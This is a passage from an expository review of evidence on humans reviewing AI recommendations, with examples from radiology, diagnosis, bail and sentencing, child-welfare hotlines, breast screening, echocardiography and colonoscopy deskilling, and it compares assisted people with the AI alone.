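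Finally, a system can show advice only when the advice is likely to help, for example by estimating whether the user would get the case right alone. Zhang calls the early results on simple tasks promising but points out that the estimate can be wrong. If the system wrongly predicts that a doctor will recognise a rare disease, it withholds advice the doctor needed.

### Expertise, task and workload

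Orson Xu, who led the skin study, told Zewe that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. The study supports this, since its 320 medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues report a benefit for specialists too, in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. But in the innovation experiment, the AI's reasons swayed experts as much as they swayed community screeners. Expertise probably protects people only where their training gives them something definite to compare the advice with, and no training lets an evaluator know for certain whether an unusual idea is promising.

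The same display can also affect colleagues differently. Among the loan specialists, men and women did equally well without AI help, but men improved nearly four times as much with it. Less experienced specialists also improved more than experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute these gaps to differences in willingness to use the AI. Their model predicts that choosing a cutoff for each specialist would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

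Of all these designs, only written explanations of logic questions clearly raised both the catch rate and the use of correct advice, and the participants were not professionals. Persuasive reasons and a well-chosen cutoff mainly make people follow the AI more. That helps if the AI is accurate and the reviewer has nothing to add, but the organisation would then have to justify having a reviewer. On the logic questions, showing probabilities made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, and the effect on how often professionals correct errors is still unclear. The hints given to pilots need testing with more people and more kinds of error.

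None of these experiments followed professionals through months of ordinary work. The innovation experiment came closest, because its evaluators screened real applications. To test whether people become complacent only because experiments are long and tiring, Zhang had 47 people judge 50 biographies, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, people decided faster and accepted more wrong advice as they went on. A display that helps with someone's first dozen cases may therefore help much less by the thousandth, so an employer would have to keep measuring the catch rate.

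## Comparisons of assisted people with the AI alone

The AI that advised the loan specialists would have been right far more often on its own than they were with its help. The most serious objection to the recommendation design is that if an AI is more accurate than the people who use it, requiring their approval may add more errors than it removes.

### Why beating the unassisted person proves little

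To find out whether review helps, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI on the same cases.

Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. They disagree in the other 26%, so the doctor's accuracy with the AI depends on how the doctor settles those disagreements.

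| What the doctor does in a disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first answer | 80% |
| Flips a coin | 85% |
| Always sides with the AI | 90% |
| Always picks the right side | 98% |

In a hypothetical case, a doctor answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly 80% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the doctor flips a coin whenever they disagree, the doctor's accuracy rises by five points to 85%. A study that didn't measure the AI alone would count this as a success for human and AI together, although the hospital would do better using only the AI. The AI is right in 69% of disagreements, so the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 69% of them to beat it. If the AI's accuracy were 99%, the doctor would have to pick the right side in more than 96% of disagreements.

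The last row shows why combining people and software is still attractive. When they fail on different cases, knowing which to believe can make decisions much more accurate.

### What two meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so nearly all of them treated the AI's output as a recommendation. The researchers measured differences as Hedges' *g*, where 1 means a gap of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

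People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). The combination fell short in decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing, it did better than either alone (0.19), but there were only 34 results and the gain could be due to chance.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, assisted people did better than unassisted people by 0.74 but worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

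Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting every output. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

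Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results that include the AI alone | 370 of 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

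The losses therefore occur with newer AI as well as older prediction software. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that the problem has grown, since the uncertainty ranges overlap and leaving out unusual experiments changes the newer figure to −0.20. The last row is more worrying, because more than nine in ten of the newer results can't show whether the person added anything to the AI.

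The new analysis does differ from the 2024 one in two ways. Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work had better results than others against both baselines. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, which they had not been before. That fits the earlier finding that explanations make people follow an AI more, because following an accurate AI raises a person's score. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as exploratory, since the experiments differed in many ways at once.

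The averages mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, so −0.35 is not simply a loss of accuracy. The comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because they are compared with the better of two measured scores, which is often partly the result of luck. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing model from another company found no wrong numbers in a separate sample of 30, but these samples are small for 420 papers.

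Despite the average loss, assisted people sometimes do better than the AI alone. On the law school questions described earlier, the AI was right 60% of the time, and people who saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time.

### Radiologists and an AI that beat most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest account of how professionals fail to benefit from good advice. In the study, 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam.

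The experiment varied whether radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for each disease and whether they saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Some radiologists read different cases under each of the four conditions. Others read the same cases under all four, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A third group read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. For each disease, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital supplied the reference answers.

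The AI was more accurate than about two-thirds of the participants, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer per case. Seeing the patient's history did improve accuracy, bringing their estimates about 5% closer to the reference answers. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably does not explain why the AI's probabilities failed to help.

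Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the radiologist was already almost certain that a disease was absent, which was the most common situation. It also helped when the probability it gave was close to 0 or 1, and did harm when that probability was in the middle. Someone who weighed evidence correctly would not lose accuracy on average from seeing more of it, so the radiologists must have combined their own judgments with the AI's badly.

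To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to radiologists' answers on the same case with and without AI:

log(odds with AI) = a + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Ideally, *a* is 0 and *b* and *d* are both 1. In the best-fitting version, *d* was 1.10, so radiologists gave their own opinion roughly the right weight, but *b* was only 0.29, so they gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

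Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The odds should become even, which is a 50% chance. If the radiologist gives the AI's output a weight of only 0.29, and we ignore the other errors, the estimate rises to just 27%.

Underweighting is the opposite of automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues proved that someone whose only mistake is to move too little towards the AI's estimate still benefits from it on average. The harm came from a second mistake, which was that radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. If the AI's output reflects only a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, a radiologist whose estimate is 20% should stay there, because moving to 27% counts the shadow twice.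 A reviewer can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still follow it in cases where it adds nothing.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's probability, the cost of a radiologist's time and the harm from a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half the decisions on airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), but only about 10% of those on abnormalities of the heart and central chest. In most of those cases, the radiologist should work without seeing the AI's output, "next to as opposed to with AI". If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, assisted reading would be best for a much larger share of cases.

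This advice comes from a calculation. Nobody in the experiment worked under such a rule, and radiologists who know they get only the hard cases may read them differently. The rule also applies to one disease at a time, but radiologists must report every abnormality on the image. Letting the AI make one diagnosis saves little time if someone still has to read the scan for the others.

The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and used only the image. A newer model that also uses the patient's notes would probably take over more cases, because the patient's history was the radiologists' main advantage. It is unclear whether radiologists would still give a better model too little weight. They had seen only 50 example cases with CheXpert, and longer experience or training might correct both mistakes.

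### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The gap between AI and physicians has become much wider on some diagnostic tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Science* published the study on 22 October. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes how several AI "doctors" each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's proposals, while the system weighs each test's expected value against its cost.

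On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 22% of the time from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians in this comparison worked without the system, so it doesn't show how they would perform with it. To improve on the system's 83%, reviewers would have to correct its wrong diagnoses at almost five times the rate at which they reject its right ones. Generalists who solve about a third of such cases on their own may struggle to do that. Specialists might manage it, and 박 cites a criticism from TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard.

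The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not establish outcomes for patients. Real patients may forget to mention a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for a result. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided which findings to write down, so even an AI that diagnoses the case "alone" depends on human work. A published case also has a known and usually interesting answer, while many people who come to a clinic have nothing seriously wrong. 박 reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun a study of the system with real patients, while EconoTimes describes the study as planned.

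Other recent results vary with the task. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of reasoning, including real emergency department cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. A model that does well once the evidence is complete may therefore be a poor choice for deciding alone which illnesses to investigate first.

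The evidence is less favorable for physicians who use such models. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a *BMJ* journal, notes that in complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar point in a newspaper essay excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025). They attribute part of the problem to physicians' doubts about AI, which is consistent with the low weight radiologists gave it in the experiment.

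*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a clinic in Nairobi that has reversed the roles, with an AI tool checking the work of medical workers. Comparing visits with and without the tool can show whether the assistance helps patients. To learn whether the clinicians improve on the AI, researchers would also need the AI's own diagnoses for the same visits.

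People and AI can also answer separately, with a fixed rule combining their answers. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of physicians and AI models gave the most accurate diagnoses, because the two make different mistakes. This is good evidence that people can still contribute. But it supports pooling independent opinions, and a physician who approves an AI's finished diagnosis no longer gives one.

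### Reasons to keep a person in charge

An organisation has a strong reason to let the AI decide when the AI alone makes fewer errors on the organisation's own cases than people using it do, and its errors are no more harmful. Medical associations have so far resisted letting the AI decide. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians holds that AI should not displace physicians' judgment, but that a recent *JAMA* article raises the possibility that physicians' supervision sometimes makes care less accurate.

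One argument for having a person approve every case is that people know things the AI doesn't. The radiology experiment supports this, since the patient's history improved accuracy. But much of that history was text, which current models can read. A hospital could test whether clinicians have useful knowledge beyond the file by giving the AI the whole file and comparing its accuracy alone with that of clinicians who also see the patient. It could also ask clinicians to name the fact behind each override, and check whether overrides based on facts outside the file are right more often than other overrides. If they aren't, such knowledge is a weak reason for having a person approve every case.

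Another reply is that an AI with better average accuracy may occasionally make a disastrous mistake that no physician would make. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that models work reliably on common cases and fail on unusual ones. They cite a test in which one of five language models mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed in the brain and placed it on the wrong side. The two conditions need fundamentally different treatments. However, the test used a single scan, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. MAI-DxO's results also count against the claim that models fail on unusual cases, because its lead over physicians was largest on the hardest cases.

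Ordinary accuracy studies can't show whether human review reduces the harm from rare, disastrous AI errors. If an AI makes such an error once in 1,000 cases, a study of 304 cases has only a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 cases. Even a study that found these errors wouldn't show that reviewers catch them. A hospital could plant severe errors in routine work, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers, and compare the total harm with and without review.

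Toma and Yusupov also object to dividing cases between people and AI. If software takes the easy cases, clinicians get only the hardest ones and may lose the skill that routine practice gives them. This prediction matters for the rule that Agarwal and colleagues favour, but it needs testing. A hospital group could randomly assign some radiologists an ordinary mix of cases and others only the hard ones, then test both groups without AI a year later. The trial should include a third group that approves AI output all day, because that could weaken skills too.

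Whether a person should have to answer for a decision to stop someone's treatment is a moral and legal question that accuracy data cannot settle. But people often also claim that a named reviewer makes care safer or helps injured patients get compensation. Researchers could test both claims by comparing hospitals where a clinician signs each output with hospitals where the institution accepts liability for the AI's decisions. If patients do as well or better under the second arrangement, neither claim justifies requiring a signature on every case.

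A patient may reasonably want a human to make a decision even if the human is more likely to be wrong, just as a patient may refuse a treatment that would probably help. A survey could measure how many patients want this, but it would need to tell them how accurate the clinician, the AI and the two together are on cases like theirs. Asking only whether people "trust AI" would not reveal what they would choose once they knew the difference. Respect for consent is a reason to offer human review to patients who want it, but it does not justify a hospital imposing less accurate care on a patient who would rather have the AI decide.

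## Records and trials from courts, child welfare and hospitals

Most studies comparing AI-assisted people with the AI alone used past or invented cases, but field data come from people whose decisions take effect. For example, a judge who releases a defendant may later read about that person in the news. Habits, caseloads, managers and colleagues also affect how people use the software at work.

The drawback is that researchers no longer set the correct answers. In a court or a child welfare office, often nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, and sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from finding out.

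### Outcomes that nobody sees

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The court eventually learns whether released defendants did either, but nobody learns whether those kept in jail would have.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 60 and jails the other 40, and six of those released miss court. The court's records would look the same whether the 40 jailed defendants were the most likely to miss court or no riskier than the rest.

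Judges, like researchers, cannot see what a detained defendant would have done if released. They hear about their mistaken releases, but a mistaken detention looks like a success, so experience can make judges more cautious without improving their predictions.

### Judges who returned to their old habits

In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million of the state's criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law clearly changed the kind of bail that judges set, but judges released only slightly more defendants. More defendants also missed court or committed crimes before trial. The changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that judges faced no oversight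 of how they used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them.

In Zhang's experiment with short biographies, by contrast, people accepted more wrong advice as they went on. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the type of task matters. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer now, and the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in predictions of what people will do later. People with algorithm aversion ignore a tool after seeing that it can be wrong, and any tool that predicts human behaviour will sometimes be wrong.

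Scores can still influence judges, especially when they come with explicit advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can point out that the tool recommended release if criticised for releasing someone.

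In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges in felony cases gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though the young are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, so in many of these overrides the judges were pursuing a goal that the score leaves out, not making prediction errors.

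*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". The paper attributes this to how the courts are organised, such as county customs about the reports judges receive before sentencing, and to changes that the state's sentencing commission had made to the tool after years of resistance. It rejects the usual explanation that judges distrust algorithms.

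Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. An override rate can't reveal this, because a judge who decides first and then cites a score that agrees leaves the same record as a judge who followed the score.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. So the worry that people will approve whatever the machine recommends looks overstated for courts. But a court gains little from an accurate tool if its judges disregard it, unless their own judgment is better than the tool's.

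### Whether the judges knew better

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in one American city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

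To make this comparison, they had to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Their method relies on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants with the same score, a strict judge releases 60% and a lenient judge releases 95%. The lenient judge's cases show how nearly everyone with that score behaves after release, including the kind of people the strict judge jails. Researchers can use these cases to estimate how many defendants would have got into trouble if the algorithm had released as many people as the strict judge did, starting with the lowest scores. They then compare that number with the strict judge's record.

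The method requires some guesswork about the few defendants whom even lenient judges keep in jail. Overrides are also assessed only by misconduct before trial. If a judge releases a single parent with a high score because the children would otherwise go into care, and the parent misses a hearing, the release counts as an error, though the judge might still defend it. However, goals other than preventing misconduct can't easily explain why a minority of judges outperformed the algorithm on accuracy and fairness together. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

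By contrast, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that the algorithm would not do better alone. The trial covered about 1,900 first arrests and randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of preliminary data by the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues, found little overall effect on decisions, with hints that the score made them more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), a later analysis that Imai also worked on, found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

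Random assignment lets researchers measure this without knowing what would have happened to every defendant. The made-up example below has 1,000 defendants in each group, and "trouble" means missing court or committing a new crime.

| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no trouble | 560 | 590 |
| Released without cash bail, trouble | 140 | 130 |
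| Cash bail required | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment should give each group about the same number of people who would cause trouble if released without cash bail. The second group has ten fewer of them among its released defendants, so it must have about ten more among those who had to pay. Likewise, if the judge released 30 more harmless people, about 30 fewer harmless people had to pay. Seeing the score would therefore have improved 40 decisions per 1,000 in this example, though the real trial found no such improvement. This calculation works even though nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

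The same method doesn't fully work for the algorithm alone, because the algorithm would release some people from whom the judge required cash bail, so researchers can only calculate a range for its accuracy. Even so, the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. Imai and colleagues' early analysis suggests this is because the score's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county considers missed hearings and new crimes very harmful.

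The decision-makers in Dane County may have resembled the best 10% in the other study, or the county's tool may have been worse. In either case, a court deciding whether to restrict overrides needs evidence about its own tool and judges.

### Call workers and a faulty score

Bail studies show whether overrides work on average, but they can't show how people respond when the software malfunctions. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare chance to observe this, and the response there remains the main field evidence that reviewers can catch errors.

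The county runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated from hundreds of data points on the family's past dealings with child welfare, courts and other services. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that somebody will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

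After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been reading some of the data as zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, and left out those that the law required the county to investigate.

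Workers did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because staffing limits the number, but it chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share it investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, the workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones.

| What the software displayed | Share investigated |
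|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

Investigators opened a case after more than half of their visits to families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of visits to other families in that range. So the workers seem to have found families who needed help even though the displayed score was too low. Missing outcomes limit this evidence too, since nobody visited the families whose reports the workers set aside.

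The workers could do this because they had evidence independent of the score. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data even when the software had read a zero. They knew how to read those records because they had made these decisions for years without a score. Participants in the heart-sound trial had little to check the AI against, and did barely better than chance once it failed completely. The two results are compatible if what matters most is whether reviewers have evidence besides the AI's output.

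The hotline figures shouldn't be treated as a catch rate, because the corrected score is also only a prediction. A worker who ignored the wrong score and "agreed" with the corrected one may still have made the wrong choice. Some reports mistakenly labeled mandatory may well have deserved an investigation anyway.

The recalculation could also exaggerate the workers' skill because it used information the county recorded after the call, such as a change in which adult was the suspected abuser. If an investigation turned up facts that raised the recalculated score, the investigation itself would make the original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did.

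Workers were also much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they behaved much as if it were correct, except in the highest range. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland courts, where people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but more readily accepted ones that were too low for violent offences. Which errors people catch may therefore depend on which mistake they fear most, and call workers probably most fear failing to send someone to visit a child in danger.

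The workers don't seem to have noticed the fault itself either. They saw a number without the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the data might have exposed the zeros. It might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. Most participants in the heart-sound trial also didn't notice that the AI had got worse. People can correct individual outputs for months without realising that the system is broken, so the county needed somebody to compare the software's inputs with its records.

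### Breast screening with fewer readings

In breast cancer screening, many of the missing outcomes eventually appear. A cancer that radiologists miss often causes symptoms before the woman's next screening. Doctors call this an *interval cancer*, and researchers can count these cancers if they wait long enough.

The Swedish MASAI trial did so for two years. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the AI-supported group's scans that scored 10, roughly a tenth of them, and one radiologist read the rest. The readers saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans. These figures come from the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, and from earlier reports from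 the trial.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the women were no worse off by these measures. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher.

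The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers would have shown up at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those would only lead to needless treatment. Later screening rounds can help distinguish the two.

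MASAI is strong evidence for using software to set how much human attention a case gets, as long as at least one person still reads every scan. It is weaker evidence about how well radiologists check the software, because the trial tested the sorting, scores and marks together. The protocol also required radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For those women, this was close to letting the system's choice stand unless a person objected.

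The German programme, known as the PRAIM study, supports the same conclusion. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women with it (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The alerts that radiologists accepted led to about 0.8 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women, which could account for most of the difference in detection, although the second reader would have found some of those cancers anyway.

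Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so the women whose scans were read with it may have differed from those whose scans were read without it. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each scan and how the software had classified it, which removes the most obvious differences but perhaps not all.

The German alerts seem to work better than laboratory results suggest. In experiments, professionals who answered before seeing the AI's advice did no better than those who saw it first, but the German alerts, which also come after the radiologist's own judgment, led radiologists to cancers they had passed over. One difference is that the alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, so each one stood out. Another is that accepting an alert only sent the scan to a conference and perhaps led to more tests, so radiologists risked little by taking a doubtful alert seriously. They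 rejected about half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the AI.

### Heart scans with an unknown author

The health care provider Kaiser Permanente has tested AI that gives a fuller recommendation, a complete draft report on an *echocardiogram*, which is an ultrasound examination of the heart. A sonographer, the technician who performs the scan, usually drafts this report, and a cardiologist corrects and signs it. According to the registration of the trial, *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, working cardiologists interpreted past scans alone, with a sonographer's help or with an AI's help. Because the scans came from past patients, these interpretations did not affect anyone's care, unlike those in MASAI.

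The results came out at a conference in November 2026. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports that the cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that they made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts. They spent 4.6 minutes finalising an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes on a report without AI.

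The cardiologists didn't know who had written each draft, so they could not be more trusting or more suspicious of the AI, and the comparison between the drafts is fair. However, a change rate near 50% doesn't show that they caught half the errors. O'Sullivan quotes Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved, as saying that there was no independent measure of the right diagnosis. A cardiologist who has already read a draft may accept its mistakes or change a correct finding. A change of one grade in one of the 15 measurements counted as substantial, and experienced cardiologists often disagree by that much.

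Tadwalkar also disputes the time saving. Cardiologists normally start from a sonographer's draft, and reviewing one took 282 seconds, only eight seconds longer than reviewing an AI draft. The time saved would be the sonographer's. The AI drafts were about as good as the sonographers' but worse than those by cardiologists. They were weak at estimating pressures on the right side of the heart and at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. If a report understates the narrowing, a patient who needs a new valve may get it too late. Hospitals should label the AI drafts, although the trial did not, so that cardiologists could check the valve with particular care.

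The AI had looked better in an earlier trial on a narrower task, assessing how well the heart pumps. *Blinded, Randomized Clinical Trial Suggests AI ‘Near-Ready For Prime Time’* (Borfitz, 2023) describes that trial, which used 3,495 scans at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and was led by David Ouyang, also an investigator on the Kaiser Permanente study. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. A full report contains many more findings, and good performance on one is weak evidence of good performance on the others.

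### Losing the skill to check

The cardiologists in these trials learned to read scans without AI, and the call workers in Allegheny County learned to judge reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work with the software already in place will catch as many errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that could not be automated. The main one is to watch the system and take over when it fails.

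People monitoring an automated plant can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their manual skills also fade without use, so they are out of practice when they must take over, and a plant that has just failed usually needs more than ordinary skill. If designers chose a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the operator can't check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. One remedy was for operators to take manual control briefly in every shift or train regularly on a simulator.

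How much of this applies to a recommendation depends on how the system is designed. A German radiologist who judges every scan before an alert appears still practises the skill. A cardiologist who edits drafts practises it less, and someone who only clicks "accept" hardly practises it at all.

The best-known medical evidence comes from *colonoscopy*, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Software can draw a box around possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months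 after.

They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain it. If the software caused the drop, the doctors missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier in about one colonoscopy in 17.

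But the software may not have caused it. The study was not randomised, and other things changed between the periods before and after AI was introduced. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, an increase of 74%. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table supports this objection. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with it than they had before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the patients or the workload had changed.

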